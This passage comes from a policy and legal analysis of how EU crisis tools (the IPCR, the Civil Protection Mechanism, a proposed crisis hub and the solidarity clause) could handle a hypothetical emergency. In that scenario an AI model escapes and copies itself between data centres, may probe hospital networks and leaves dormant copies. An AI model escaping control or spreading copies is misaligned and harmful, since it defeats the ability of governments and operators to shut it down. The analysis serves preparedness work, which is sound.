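The draft can become EU law only if ministers vote for it and it has a legal basis outside the IPCR decision. That decision sets out procedures for handling a crisis but gives no power to restrict a company or instruct a government. Its preamble requires the response to respect the powers of the institutions and the responsibilities of member states. Lawyers would have to base the suspension on another treaty article. Article 114 TFEU is one candidate, though a law based on it would also need the European Parliament's agreement.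 Using one of the treaties' emergency clauses might be faster, if the case meets its conditions.

Without such a basis, the Council could only adopt conclusions or a recommendation, which State B could lawfully ignore. The leaflet also lists Coreper and the European Council among the bodies that may decide on EU action, but a call for a halt from either would also be a political commitment, even if all 27 prime ministers and presidents had signed it.

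The preparation could still save time. The Commission attends from the first roundtable, so its lawyers could draft a formal proposal while the governments negotiate. The Commission could also decide during the discussion to use its own powers under the AI Act, which require no Council vote.

### How Presidencies have used it

The Council's list of activations shows the range of crises for which governments have wanted this kind of coordination.

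| Subject | Start and mode | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Migration and refugees | Information-sharing in October 2015, full in November 2015 | Active in full mode |
| COVID-19 | Information-sharing at first, full on 2 March 2020 | Ended 4 May 2023 |
| Russia's war against Ukraine | Full on 27 February 2022 | Active in full mode |
| Earthquake in Türkiye and Syria | Full, after the earthquake of 6 February 2023 | Ended 2 May 2023 |
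| Middle East | Monitoring on 16 October 2023, full on 19 October 2023 | Active in full mode; also used for Iran in 2026 |
| Foreign interference in the European elections | Information-sharing on 24 April 2024 | Ended 25 June 2024; monitoring until June 2025 |
| Hantavirus | Information-sharing in spring 2026 | Ended 3 July 2026; monitoring page open |
| Ebola | Monitoring only, from 1 June 2026 | Monitoring |

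The Council dates the first stage of the COVID-19 activation to December 2019. This is probably a mistake, because China reported the first cluster of cases only on the last day of that month.

Iran has no row of its own because the IPCR had already been active since the start of the war in Gaza, as CNA noted in March 2026. The Cypriot Presidency could therefore call an emergency meeting without a new activation. The Council returned to the IPCR in July, when the agenda of a working party on crisis preparedness included the Council of the EU's restricted paper *Cross-sectoral crisis coordination in Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR)* (2026).

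Past activations give some idea of how fast a Presidency moves. France activated the full mode three days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began. Spain opened a monitoring page nine days after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and moved to full activation three days later. The rules require no waiting period, so a Presidency could activate the IPCR within hours of a phone call from State A. But even three days would be slow if a model were copying itself between data centres. Both earlier crises were also public and obviously serious from the start. A Presidency with only a technical report and the concerns of a few employees would probably want more time.

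Full activation also does not guarantee urgency. The migration activation has been in full mode for 11 years. In 2023, Sweden tried to change this practice. It promised in a note to keep the IPCR for acute crises, to call roundtables when events required them, and to consider downgrading activations that had not needed a roundtable for a long time. Sweden ended the COVID-19 and earthquake activations that May, but those for migration and Ukraine are still running.

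### What officials have rehearsed

None of the activations began with a failure of technology, so exercises are the best indication of whether officials have prepared for one. The EU's main crisis exercise, EU Integrated Resolve 2026, ran from 19 October to 20 November. It tested how existing EU mechanisms would cope with a "hybrid" crisis, one that mixes different kinds of threat, with scenarios inside and outside the EU. According to The Brussels Times' *EU crisis exercise simulates 'hybrid threats' across borders* (2026), the Council also wanted to practise coordination with international partners. The newspaper's summary does not mention AI. The Council's detailed instructions, *Exercise Instructions (EXINST) EU Integrated Resolve 2026 (EU IR 26)* (2026), went to Coreper in May but are restricted, and no results seem to be public yet.

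More is known about the previous edition of the exercise, which the EU ran in parallel with NATO in autumn 2024. Fourteen member states took part, according to the European Commission's *Programme of major crisis management exercises* (2024). The scenarios covered cyberattacks, a chemical incident, threats to critical infrastructure and the evacuation of citizens. The Baltic Times' *EU practices dealing with massive hybrid attacks as part of crisis exercise* (2024) describes simulated attacks that severely disrupted electricity and communications. The Hungarian military website defence.hu reported that participants used the IPCR's tools to respond. The Commission department that contains the AI Office took part, so at least some of the department's staff should know how the mechanism works.

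A separate exercise in June 2026 came closer to the technical side of an AI emergency. About 5,000 experts practised responding to a simulated cyberattack on rail and maritime networks, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). It was the first EU-wide test of the Cyber Blueprint, under which a warning would pass from national response teams up to the Council.

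None of these published scenarios involves an AI system out of control. Officials may have practised more than the public descriptions suggest, since restricted papers may contain such a scenario and a hybrid scenario can easily include attackers who use AI. But rehearsing an attack on the railways is only partial preparation, because every government wants the trains to run again, while in an AI emergency governments may disagree about whether to switch the system off at all. The people who understand the system best may also work for the company that wants to keep it on.

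Filling this gap would take little effort. Under Article 12, the Presidency organises IPCR exercises, in which governments take part voluntarily. Lithuania, which holds the Presidency in the first half of 2027, could run one in which two member states receive the same evidence about an escaped model and reach opposite conclusions.

### What the Presidency could order

On the first day of the hypothetical case, the Presidency could act without a vote. It could activate the IPCR in full, call States A, B and C to a roundtable that evening, and tell the Commission and the EEAS which questions their first report should answer. It could also put a draft on the ambassadors' agenda for the next morning and propose common public messages, so that States A and B did not contradict each other about whether the event was a catastrophe or a false alarm.

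All of these are instructions about meetings, papers and timing. The Presidency could not order State B to disconnect a data centre or the company to stop training, and it could not require either to open its logs to inspectors. State B could stay away from the roundtable without breaching the decision. Activation also does not prevent a government from acting alone, as many did when they closed their borders in March 2020, when the IPCR was already in full mode.

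Whether this is enough depends largely on why State B is refusing. If its government doubts the evidence, a well-prepared roundtable could change its mind within a day. If it accepts the evidence but has decided the copies are worth the risk, another meeting is unlikely to help. State A would then need to find an authority with binding power over the company or over the machines in State B.

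## Can the Union Civil Protection Mechanism stop an AI system, or only deal with the damage?

The Union Civil Protection Mechanism sends practical help, such as firefighters, doctors and generators, to a country that asks for it. It gives nobody the power to shut down a data centre, so State A could not rely on it for the binding power that the IPCR lacks. The Mechanism could still make a halt more likely, because a government may be more willing to switch off an AI system if other countries will help its hospitals manage without the system.

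The Mechanism dates from 2001. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the law that now governs it, Decision No 1313/2013/EU, in 2013 and have amended it several times. All 27 member states take part, along with several other countries such as Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine, and any country in the world can ask for help.

### From a request to a delivery

Suppose an AI-driven attack has cut the power to several cities in State A. State A's civil protection authority sends a request to the ERCC, the Commission's crisis centre, that is as specific as possible, for example for 200 generators of a certain size. The ERCC forwards the request to the other governments through a shared web platform. Each government must promptly decide whether it can help and report its answer, which may be no. State A chooses among the offers, the ERCC helps to arrange transport, and State A's authorities direct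 the foreign teams.

Governments can make these offers on the spot, but they also register some teams and equipment in advance in the European Civil Protection Pool. The Pool saves time because the ERCC already knows what is available and whether it meets common standards. Each country still makes the final decision on deploying what it has registered, and it can refuse because of an emergency at home or, in exceptional cases, for other serious reasons.

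The EU created a reserve called rescEU in 2019 for disasters that require more help than governments can offer. The EU pays for most of it, and member states host most of the equipment. The Commission decides where to send it, in close coordination with the host country and the country that asked for help, and chooses between countries when their requests conflict. This authority is the closest the Mechanism comes to binding power, and it applies only to rescEU. Even within rescEU, some firefighting aircraft are national ones that the EU helps to fund, and the governments that provide them still decide whether they fly.

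Cost is rarely a good reason to refuse, because the EU generally covers at least 75% of the transport or operating costs of a deployment.

The Commission counted 106 activations of the Mechanism in 2022 and 66 in 2023. In July 2026, France and Portugal activated it over the summer's first major forest fires, Agence Europe reported. In August, four rescEU helicopters based in Czechia, Romania and Slovakia went to fight wildfires in Serbia, along with ground crews from Germany and Romania, according to the European Commission's *EU sends urgent support to Serbia as wildfires intensify* (2026). Besides aircraft, rescEU includes medical supplies, field hospitals, shelters, generators, and equipment for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear accidents.

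### What it could send in an AI emergency

An AI emergency would probably qualify for this help. The Decision defines a disaster as any situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property. A government can ask for assistance when a disaster is imminent, so State A could ask before the escaped model had hurt anyone.

The table sorts the tasks in an AI emergency by what the Mechanism could contribute.

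| Task | What the Mechanism could send | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep hospitals and water plants running in a blackout | Generators and engineers | Repair or replace the software they depend on |
| Treat casualties | Medical teams, field hospitals, medicines, evacuation flights | Require another country to admit patients |
| Deal with a pathogen or poison made with AI help | Detection and decontamination teams, protective equipment | Arrest the person responsible |
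| Trace copies of a model | Technical experts, if a government offers them | Search a data centre without the host country's consent |
| Stop training, use or supply of the model | Nothing | Issue an order to a company, a data centre or a government |

It is doubtful that the Mechanism could help trace copies of the AI system. The Pool was developed around fires, floods and earthquakes, so a team that can find an AI model on thousands of rented machines would probably have to come from an ad hoc offer during the emergency. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is a more likely source. Either way, the specialists could examine a data centre in State B only if State B agreed, and State B has little reason to ask for help against a danger it doubts.

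The Decision places one useful duty on State B. When an imminent disaster could affect other countries, the government on whose territory it is likely to occur must notify them without delay. State B may know more than anyone about where the copies are running. But it could reply that no disaster is imminent, which is what the two governments disagree about. The Commission could take State B to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to notify, but a judgment would come far too late.

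The Mechanism could be more useful in reducing the harm caused by a halt. If State B refuses because its hospitals rely on the model, other countries could send medical staff for extra shifts, take some of its patients and lend it equipment. State B could ask for the teams before the shutdown, because the Decision lets governments request the temporary placement of teams when the risk of a disaster is high. A planned shutdown that endangered patients would arguably count as a disaster too, since the definition does not exclude harm from a government's own precautions.

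This would work better for some forms of dependence than others. A generator can replace a power supply within hours, but a model that reads X-rays or schedules operations is harder to replace. A visiting radiologist, for example, may not speak the language or know the hospital's records. Even after a partial offer, though, State B's government would have to explain why it still preferred to keep the copies running.

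### Italy's request for masks

In late February 2020, as COVID-19 spread through northern Italy, the Italian government asked for face masks through the Mechanism. The ERCC forwarded the request to the member states, but none offered masks. Two weeks later Maurizio Massari, Italy's ambassador to the EU, complained in Politico that no EU country had responded.

The other governments had followed the rules, which required them only to consider the request and answer it. Each expected to need its masks at home within weeks, and some had restricted exports. The ERCC could not meet the request either, because rescEU was less than a year old and had firefighting aircraft but no masks.

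Help was slow to reach Italy, which was in the middle of an epidemic. The Commission added a medical stockpile to rescEU on 19 March, doctors and nurses from Romania and Norway reached northern Italy in April, and by early May Italy had received masks from the new stock.

Voluntary help works well when a disaster strikes one country and its neighbours have capacity to spare, as they usually do in a forest fire. An AI system that attacked power grids across Europe would put every government back in the position it was in that February. Each would keep its generators. Each would probably be even more reluctant to lend its AI specialists, because they are few, they would be busy at home, and money could not produce more of them in a week.

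The comparison with masks is too pessimistic in one respect, because a country can share a program for detecting copies of a model and still use it itself. Governments would therefore have less reason to hoard the program, although an intelligence service might object to sharing it if it revealed the service's methods.

In May 2021, Parliament and the Council responded to the pandemic by adopting Regulation (EU) 2021/836. It lets the Commission buy or rent rescEU equipment itself in urgent cases, where previously it had to rely on a member state. The Mechanism's budget rose to about €3.3 billion for 2021-2027, including money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The reform also introduced "disaster resilience goals", non-binding targets for how well countries should be able to cope with disasters.

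The Commission now has more to send when governments have nothing to offer, but the reform left national help voluntary. If Italy made its request for masks today and rescEU had run out, the other governments could again lawfully leave it unanswered.

### The Commission's plan for 2028

In July 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the 2013 Decision entirely. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would apply from January 2028 and provide €10.675 billion over seven years. That is about three times the Mechanism's current budget, but this comparison overstates the increase because the new amount also covers health emergencies, which the EU now funds mostly from a separate programme.

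The Commission mainly argues that crises increasingly affect several parts of society at once, while the EU's shared equipment still serves "traditional" civil protection, such as firefighting and medical stockpiles. It considered only strengthening the existing Mechanism, or putting all EU preparedness money into a single fund. It rejected the fund as unworkable and chose to combine civil protection with health emergencies and add a new centre for crises that cut across sectors.

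The proposal does not single out AI, though its preamble covers technological disasters and "undefined hybrid disasters or emergencies". Several of its details would help in an AI emergency:

- In urgent cases, the Commission could add new kinds of equipment to rescEU through a fast procedure.
- Expert teams could include staff from EU institutions, so people from the AI Office could join a mission.
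- The ERCC could send public warnings by satellite for a member state that asked, which would be valuable if an attack had disabled its phone networks.
- The ERCC would have equipment for handling EU classified information, unlike the IPCR web platform, which can carry only the lowest level.

Under Article 20, a country that registers a team in the Pool would still make the "ultimate decision" on deploying it and would keep command of it abroad. Italy's experience could therefore happen again under the new law, and the main protection against that would be a larger EU reserve.

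### The Crisis Coordination Hub

The proposal's most novel part is the Crisis Coordination Hub, which would build on the ERCC's staff and systems. The ERCC would keep running civil protection operations. The hub would monitor risks that could affect several sectors at once, issue regular briefings on them, and coordinate with national authorities, Commission departments and other EU bodies. Its definition of a crisis includes an imminent disaster that could affect several sectors. An escaped model that hospitals and businesses depend on could fit this definition well.

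One provision in Article 27 might matter more for AI than anything else in the proposal. It would require the hub to have a framework for receiving crisis notices that reach the Commission under other EU laws. If the Commission applied this to reports under the AI Act, it could close the gap between the AI Office and the ERCC. But the provision sets no deadline, and it would not help with an escape that the company was not required to report.

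Under Article 29, the hub could support the response to a crisis in any of these situations:

- The IPCR is in full activation.
- A member state has invoked the solidarity clause.
- The Council has asked for the hub's support.
- The EU or the World Health Organization has declared a health emergency.
- A response has begun under another EU "risk management instrument".

The last condition is the vaguest, because the proposal does not define the term. The Commission could argue that an AI Office order restricting a model under the AI Act counts as such a response. If that argument succeeded, the hub could act without waiting for the Presidency or the Council. This would be hard to reconcile with the proposal's explanatory text, where the Commission writes that the Council should trigger the new arrangements because of "national sensitivities" about expanding the EU's role in crises.

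Once one of these conditions applied, the EU could pay up to 100% of the costs of its support. The Commission could also buy equipment and related services to fill gaps. In the hypothetical case, it might buy servers and conventional software so that State B's hospitals could work without the model. State B would still have to accept the servers and software and decide to switch the copies off.

### What the governments want to change

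Member states have been wary of the hub. Cyprus, which chaired the Council's work in the first half of 2026, received more than 2,500 drafting suggestions and comments on the regulation, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency progress report on the proposal for a Regulation* (2026). Governments worried that the hub might duplicate existing crisis bodies, overlap with the ERCC or weaken the Mechanism's civilian character. They also objected that it was unclear how the hub would use and combine sensitive data, and they wanted a say in which tasks it took on.

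Cyprus revised the plan to meet these concerns and renamed the hub the "Cross-sectoral Crisis Support Hub". Dropping "coordination" from the name fits the governments' preference for a body that assists them rather than leads them. The dispute over data would matter a great deal in an AI emergency. Investigators would need a map of every data centre running a dangerous model, but that map would also show a hostile state or a capable AI system where the weak points are. State B might cite this risk as a respectable reason to withhold the map.

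Cyprus also wanted the Mechanism to concentrate on "consequence management", meaning dealing with the effects of a disaster whatever its cause. The Council of the EU's *Second partial Presidency Compromise on Cluster 2 of UCPM-HER* (2026), a working draft from February, defines response as including actions to save lives and protect property, "excluding law enforcement, intelligence or other measures involving the use of force". National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

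Under that wording, a foreign team could supply a hospital with electricity after a police raid on a data centre but could not take part in the raid. The draft also leaves forensics and detection aimed at imminent security threats to other policy areas, so tracing a stolen model might fall outside the Mechanism if State A treated the theft as a security matter. The Presidency marked the definition of "response" for further discussion and circulated later drafts, so the final wording may differ.

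The governments would also limit the Commission's freedom to expand rescEU. The Commission proposed to define the types of equipment in the reserve through implementing rules, which a committee of national representatives can oppose. The February draft would require it to get the Council's approval for each new type. An AI response team could still join rescEU, but its supporters would need to persuade the Council well before an emergency.

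### Where the negotiations stand

Parliament and the Council must agree on a single text before the regulation becomes law. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 12 November 2026, by 424 votes to 105 with 83 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands €12.42b boost for disaster response and health crises* (2026) reports that Parliament wants €12.42 billion, with 40% for civil protection, 40% for health emergencies and the rest flexible. Its other requests include a firefighting fleet from 2028, better mapping of vulnerable places and a legal status for volunteers. These are sensible priorities for fires and floods, but they would do little about a dangerous AI model.

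The Council agreed its partial negotiating position eight days later (Council of the EU, *MFF 2028-2034*, 2026). The programme's funding depends on the separate negotiations over the EU's 2028-2034 budget, according to Bonini's *Protezione civile europea, Consiglio UE vuole bilancio pluriennale per renderla "più forte"* (2026). In June, the Presidency's draft of that budget gave the programme €10.241 billion, slightly less than the Commission had proposed and more than €2 billion below Parliament's figure.

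Two EU advisory opinions, neither binding on the negotiators, have contributed to the debate. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, adopted its opinion in February 2026, and the Council's civil protection working party heard a presentation of it in April. *Union Civil Protection Mechanism* (2026), from the European Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, warns that the Commission's budget "might not be sufficient". It also proposes adding sabotage and disruptions of critical infrastructure to the regulation's list of disasters, which would make it easier to argue that an AI-driven attack on a power grid counts as one.

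At the end of 2026, both institutions are ready to negotiate, and Lithuania will take over negotiating for the Council in January. Even if they agree quickly, the 2013 Decision will remain in force until the end of 2027, so there would be no hub to turn to in an AI emergency before then.

### Could the hub give orders?

The Commission's proposal would not let the hub instruct a government or a company. Governments would have to name contact points, notify others of disasters that could cross borders, and send the Commission summaries of their national risk assessments at least every five years. Companies appear mainly as suppliers, training partners and donors of relief goods. The hub could ask a cloud provider for help, but the provider could ignore the request without breaching the regulation.

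The published Council drafts suggest that the hub would have less authority. The Brussels Times' summary of Parliament's position also mentions no power to give orders, and focuses on money, equipment and planning.

The new law would be a regulation, and so binding throughout the EU, but none of its articles requires anyone to obey the hub.

Adding such a power during the negotiations would be difficult. The proposal is based on Articles 196 and 168(5) TFEU, which cover civil protection and health and exclude harmonising national laws, and on a third article about the EU's financial rules. A power to close a data centre or withdraw an AI model from the market would need a firmer legal basis, such as Article 114.

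## Would an AI emergency count as a man-made disaster under the solidarity clause?

An AI emergency that had already caused severe harm would almost certainly count as a man-made disaster under the solidarity clause. It is less clear whether an escaped model that had hurt nobody would count, and a government that could switch the model off would probably not meet a different condition of the clause. The answer matters because help through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism is voluntary, while the solidarity clause makes assistance a duty once a member state invokes it by formally asking for help.

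Lawyers would have to work almost entirely from the legal texts because there is little precedent. Finabel (2023), a European centre for cooperation between armies, called the use of the EU's two assistance clauses "almost negligible". The only case it found was France's request after the Paris attacks of November 2015. France made that request under the mutual defence clause, which covers armed aggression, rather than the solidarity clause.

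### The treaty and the 2014 Decision

Article 222(1) TFEU, in the version that the European Union (2020) consolidated, requires the EU and its members to "act jointly in a spirit of solidarity" when terrorists attack a member state or a natural or man-made disaster strikes one. The EU must mobilise all its instruments, including any military resources that governments make available, for four purposes:

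- to prevent the terrorist threat in the territory of the member states
- to protect democratic institutions and civilians from any terrorist attack
- to assist a member state in its territory after a terrorist attack, if its political authorities ask
- to assist a member state in its territory after a natural or man-made disaster, if its political authorities ask

The detailed rules are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 24 June 2014* (2014). A member state must meet five conditions to invoke the clause:

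1. There is a terrorist attack or a disaster. Article 3 uses the Civil Protection Mechanism's definition of a disaster, a situation that "has or may have a severe impact" on people, property or the environment.
2. The event is a crisis, by the same test of wide-ranging impact or political significance that applies to the IPCR.
3. The affected state has already used the means available nationally and from the EU, and considers that the crisis "clearly overwhelms" its response capabilities (Article 4).
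4. The state's own political authorities make the request. They send it to the Presidency and, through the ERCC, to the President of the Commission.
5. The event affects the territory described in Article 2. This covers land, internal waters, territorial sea and airspace, as well as infrastructure such as gas platforms in a member state's exclusive economic zone or on its continental shelf.

The Decision does not define "man-made" or list the events that qualify. In *The "Solidarity Clause" of the European Union*, Martino (2016) finds the term so broad that a government could invoke the clause over a large influx of migrants. A disaster caused by a malfunctioning AI system fits the term much more easily.

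The lack of a list was already a concern while the EU was drafting the rules. A 2012 draft resolution of the European Parliament called for enough flexibility to cover cyberattacks, pandemics and energy shortages. One member wanted Parliament to call for the uncertainties to be cleared up instead, according to Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Helmut SCHOLZ related to 2012/2223(INI)*. The final Decision kept the flexibility and did not clear up the uncertainties.

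However, the impact must be severe. The *Joint Proposal for a Council Decision* (2012), by the European Commission and the High Representative, required only an "adverse" impact, but the Council changed this to "severe". A model that ran up a large bill for stolen computing time would have an adverse impact on the cloud provider, but hardly a severe one on State A.

### Prevention and assistance

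The treaty mentions prevention only for terrorism. For disasters it provides only for assistance, and EUR-Lex's *Solidarity clause*, the EU's own summary, makes the same distinction. This seriously limits the clause's usefulness in an AI emergency, because the main purpose of a halt is usually to prevent harm.

The strongest argument that the solidarity clause covers a danger that has not yet caused harm is the phrase "may have" in Article 3. Villani (2021), in *The Concept of Solidarity within EU Disaster Response Law*, concludes from this phrase that a government can invoke the clause over a potential disaster as well as an actual one. The Council could have written only "has" if it had wanted to limit the clause to disasters that had already caused damage.

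A government that opposed a halt could argue that the treaty requires a "victim", which suggests that something has already happened, and that a Council decision cannot widen the treaty. It could also point out that the 2014 Decision defines "response" as action to address a disaster's "immediate adverse consequences", which seems to exclude action to prevent the disaster. It could add that the Civil Protection Mechanism's rules expressly allow requests when a disaster is imminent, while the Decision does not.

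The drafting history somewhat supports this narrower reading. The 2012 proposal would have let a government invoke the clause over an "actual or imminent terrorist attack", and described it as a framework for "extraordinary threat or damage". The Council removed the word "imminent". Villani points out that the removal fits poorly with Article 222, which expressly includes the prevention of terrorism, and considers it unsettled when the clause begins to apply. But the history does not settle the question for disasters, because the proposal applied "imminent" only to terrorist attacks and its definition of a disaster already included "may have".

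The two wordings are compatible if the situation must already exist but its severe impact may still be to come. Suppose a dam has cracked above a town. The crack is a situation that may have a severe impact, and the town already has to deal with its consequences by evacuating people. If an engineer only thinks the dam might crack in ten years, there is a risk but no disaster. An escaped model is more like the cracked dam, while the clause probably does not cover a training run that some employees expect to produce a dangerous model, since that is closer to the engineer's forecast.

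On this reading, the clause fits some kinds of halt better than others. Finding the escaped copies and switching them off deals with an immediate consequence of the escape. Stopping the company from training a more capable successor is much harder to describe as a response to this escape, because it would prevent the next one. If the original model were still sending out copies, though, State A could fairly argue that stopping it was part of responding to the current escape.

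For more distant dangers, the treaty provides only for threat assessments. Article 222(4) requires the European Council to assess regularly the threats facing the EU, and the Decision allows it to ask the Commission, the High Representative and EU agencies for reports on particular threats. It could request a report on escaped AI models without waiting for an emergency or for a member state to invoke the clause. But unless the European Council decided otherwise, the report could draw only on existing EU assessments and on information that governments chose to provide.

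### When a state could simply switch the system off

The condition about capacity would be the hardest for a government seeking a halt to meet. Suppose the escaped model runs in a single data centre in State A, where the law allows a minister to order the operator to disconnect it. State A would need only a signed order and perhaps a few police officers. It could not sensibly claim that the crisis clearly overwhelms it, and until the minister signs, it has not used the national means available. A government that hesitates because closing the data centre would be expensive or unpopular still has the capacity to act.

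Because "response" is defined as dealing with consequences, the condition is even harder to meet before any harm occurs. State A has to show that the crisis overwhelms its response capabilities, which is difficult when there are few consequences to deal with.

The governments that negotiated the Decision wanted a high threshold. According to Villani, some feared that poorly prepared countries would rely on the others instead of paying for their own preparations. In 2011, national delegations agreed that only exceptional emergencies should trigger the clause, and that the criteria should account for differences in member states' size and capacities. The 2012 proposal required a situation that "overwhelms" the state, and the Council added the word "clearly".

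A state that can close its own data centres might still qualify in a few circumstances:

- The copies that threaten it are running in other countries, beyond the reach of its orders.
- Switching the model off would itself cause severe harm, for example because hospitals depend on it, and the state cannot manage that harm alone.
- It can stop the machines but does not have the specialists to find out whether dormant copies remain.

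A government might also argue that no law allows it to order a halt. This argument is weaker because "response capabilities" more naturally means people and equipment, and because other governments could reply that State A's parliament should pass an emergency law. It would be stronger if the national constitution prevented the parliament from acting quickly.

The state must also have tried what the EU can offer. This includes the Civil Protection Mechanism, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve and probably the Commission's powers over AI companies. State A would therefore have to turn to the authority that could restrict the company before it invoked the clause. Martino concludes that a government probably cannot invoke the clause while other EU help is still under way and has to exhaust the other instruments first. If a model copies itself within hours, following this order strictly could use up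 the time in which a halt was still possible.

In practice, nobody checks whether a state is overwhelmed before it invokes the clause. Martino emphasises that the test is whether the affected state "considers" itself overwhelmed, so it could invoke the clause without having tried anything else. According to Villani, the governments of Denmark, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom wanted the Council to share in the assessment. Researchers suggested a minimum level of severity and a catalogue of qualifying disasters. The final Decision contains none of these safeguards. However, at the first meeting after an invocation, the other governments would surely ask why State A's minister had not signed the order.

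State A's lawyers might also argue that the capacity test does not apply to help from other member states. The test appears in the Decision, not in the treaty, and the Council of the European Union wrote in the preamble that the Decision covers only what the EU does. The Decision does not regulate the separate duty of member states to assist each other under Article 222(2), so State A could ask other governments for help directly under the treaty without claiming to be overwhelmed. Villani disagrees, arguing by analogy that help from other governments is also a last resort. The wording favours State A, but no government has invoked the clause, so there is no practice to settle the point.

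### Five versions of the emergency

Varying the hypothetical case shows which conditions cause difficulty. In the table's first four versions, State A makes the request.

| Version | Disaster or terrorist attack? | Capacity clearly overwhelmed? | Valid request? | Effects in EU territory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a power failure | Yes, if severe | Yes, if long and widespread | Yes | Yes |
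| Escaped model has done no harm | Arguable | Doubtful | Yes | Arguable |
| Terrorist group uses a model | Yes for an attack and for some threats; doubtful for a secret plot | Depends on the damage | Yes | Yes |
| System outside the EU causes harm inside it | Yes, if severe | More likely, since State A cannot close the laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| Host government refuses to invoke | Arguable | Doubtful | No for the host; neighbours can ask only for themselves | Only if the effects reach or threaten a neighbour |

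If an AI system cut the power to several cities in State A, the event would be a disaster whatever the cause. State A could ask for help before establishing whether a design fault, a criminal or a foreign government was responsible. Fazio, in *The EU's Mutual Defence Clause*, reports the legal scholar Aurel Sari's argument that the solidarity clause covers sabotage too minor to count as an armed attack. The Egmont Institute's *This Means War! Operationalising Art. 42.7 TEU* likewise recommends keeping the mutual defence clause for war and using instruments such as the solidarity clause for lesser incidents. Its example is an incident that a dozen experts could resolve, which might be too small to overwhelm a member state.

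Lawyers would therefore argue mainly about scale. State A's own engineers could handle a blackout of a few hours, but a week-long blackout might exhaust the country's generators and everything the Civil Protection Mechanism could send.

They could also disagree about where the help may take place. Article 222(1) provides for assistance to a member state "in its territory". This clearly covers generators for State A's hospitals, but if the system causing the blackout runs in State B, shutting it down there is not obviously assistance in State A's territory. State A could answer that assistance counts as being in its territory if people there benefit from it, and that Article 222(2), on the duty of the other member states, does not contain the words "in its territory".

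If a model has escaped but done no harm, State A could reasonably argue that the escape is a disaster, because a situation already exists that may have a severe impact. State B would reply that "may" cannot cover every possibility, however remote. The Decision sets no minimum probability, so the outcome would depend on the technical evidence. Logs of the model trying to enter a hospital's network would help State A much more than an employee's general fears.

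Even with good evidence, State A would struggle to meet the capacity condition. Its best argument would be that its specialists could not trace the copies even after it had called on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. A small country with few AI experts could make this argument more convincingly than a large one.

An escape might also lead to months of searching for dormant copies. Villani notes that the Decision does not specify whether the clause covers long or repeated crises. But an invocation stays active until the invoking state indicates that it is no longer needed, so State A could probably keep it active during the search.

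**Terrorist use of an AI model**

The Decision takes its definition of a terrorist attack from EU criminal law. Villani reads this as now referring to Directive 2017/541, which replaced the 2002 law that the Decision cites. The directive covers listed offences committed with one of three aims: seriously intimidating a population, unduly compelling a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting, or seriously destabilising a country's basic structures.

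Some threats count as attacks under this definition. Martino gives the example of a group that threatens to destroy a government facility to destabilise the country. If a group threatened to do this with an AI model, State A might be able to invoke the clause before anything had happened. That would put it in a better position than a state facing an escaped model that had made no threats and had no terrorist behind it.

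A secret plot is a harder case. The treaty requires the EU to prevent the terrorist threat, even without a request. But Article 222(1) opens by referring to a member state that is already the object of an attack, and the Decision allows an invocation only "in the event of" an attack or a disaster. If the police discovered a group using a model to design a pathogen, one lawyer could cite the treaty's duty of prevention, and another could reply that the Council has provided no procedure for using it. The member state might instead call the plot a potential disaster, but it would still have to show that it was overwhelmed, which would be hard if the police could arrest the group and seize its computers.

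If a gang used an AI model to lock hospital files for ransom, the attack would probably not meet the definition of a terrorist attack, because the gang's aim is money. It could still be a man-made disaster if it endangered enough patients.

The Decision applies whether an event begins inside or outside the member states, as long as its effects fall within the territory the Decision covers. If an AI system run by a laboratory in the United States disabled hospitals in State A, State A could invoke the clause. State A would also meet the capacity condition more easily than if the laboratory were on its own territory, because it could not order a US laboratory to stop. Other governments might still ask whether State A had tried to block the system's connections to its own networks.

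Invoking the clause would not give the EU authority over the laboratory. Article 2 binds the EU to international law when it uses these arrangements and forbids it to "encroach upon the rights of non-Member States". The EU could send experts and equipment to State A, but it could not order the US laboratory to shut down its system.

Digital harm could also raise a dispute about territory. Patients in State A's hospitals are plainly in its territory, even if the hospitals' software runs abroad. The location of the harm is less clear if an AI system destroys records that State A's companies keep on servers on another continent. State A could argue that the harm occurred at home because the companies there can no longer operate, while a sceptical government could say that the damaged property was never in the EU.

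The location of the computers might matter too. The 2012 proposal would have covered ships in international waters, but the Council left them out. A data centre fixed to the seabed in a member state's exclusive economic zone could count as infrastructure under Article 2, but one on a ship in international waters would not. Harm on land would qualify in both cases.

In the final version, the copies run in State B, which does not want help even though its neighbours are alarmed. Agence Europe's *Implementation of solidarity clause* (2014) describes invocation as a prerogative of the affected member state, so neither the neighbours nor the Commission can invoke the clause for it. On Villani's reading, a regional government inside State B could not invoke it either, because the Decision requires a request from the central authorities.

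State A could still make its own request. The Decision does not define "affected", and an event that begins in one member state can affect another. If the copies in State B had already disrupted State A's hospitals, State A would plainly be affected. If they had caused alarm among its ministers but no disruption, State A would have to rely on "may have" again and show that the copies could have a severe impact on its own territory. Several neighbours could each make a request on this basis, which would put more political pressure on State B even if the legal argument was uncertain.

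State A would be asking for help against the effects of a system that State B could switch off. State A's capacity might be overwhelmed while State B's was not, and under Article 4, only the requesting state's capacity counts. The EU could then help State A protect its hospitals and networks while copies of the system kept running in State B.

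## What must governments do once the solidarity clause is invoked?

Once a state invokes the clause, the EU institutions must use whatever instruments could help, and the other governments must assist that state. But each government chooses what kind of assistance to give, so if State B were asked to switch off the model, it could send generators instead.

Suppose the escaped copies in State B have disrupted several hospitals in State A, and State A has invoked the clause. Article 222(1) TFEU sets out what the EU must do for State A, and Article 222(2) sets out what the other member states must do.

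### What the EU institutions must do

Article 5 of the Council of the European Union's 2014 Decision, *Arrangements for the implementation by the Union of the solidarity clause*, sets out the EU's duties. When the clause is invoked, the Presidency automatically activates the IPCR in full, which also informs the other governments of the invocation.

The Council then sets the political direction of the response. Meanwhile, the Commission and the High Representative must:

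- identify the EU instruments that can best contribute, and take all necessary measures available under them
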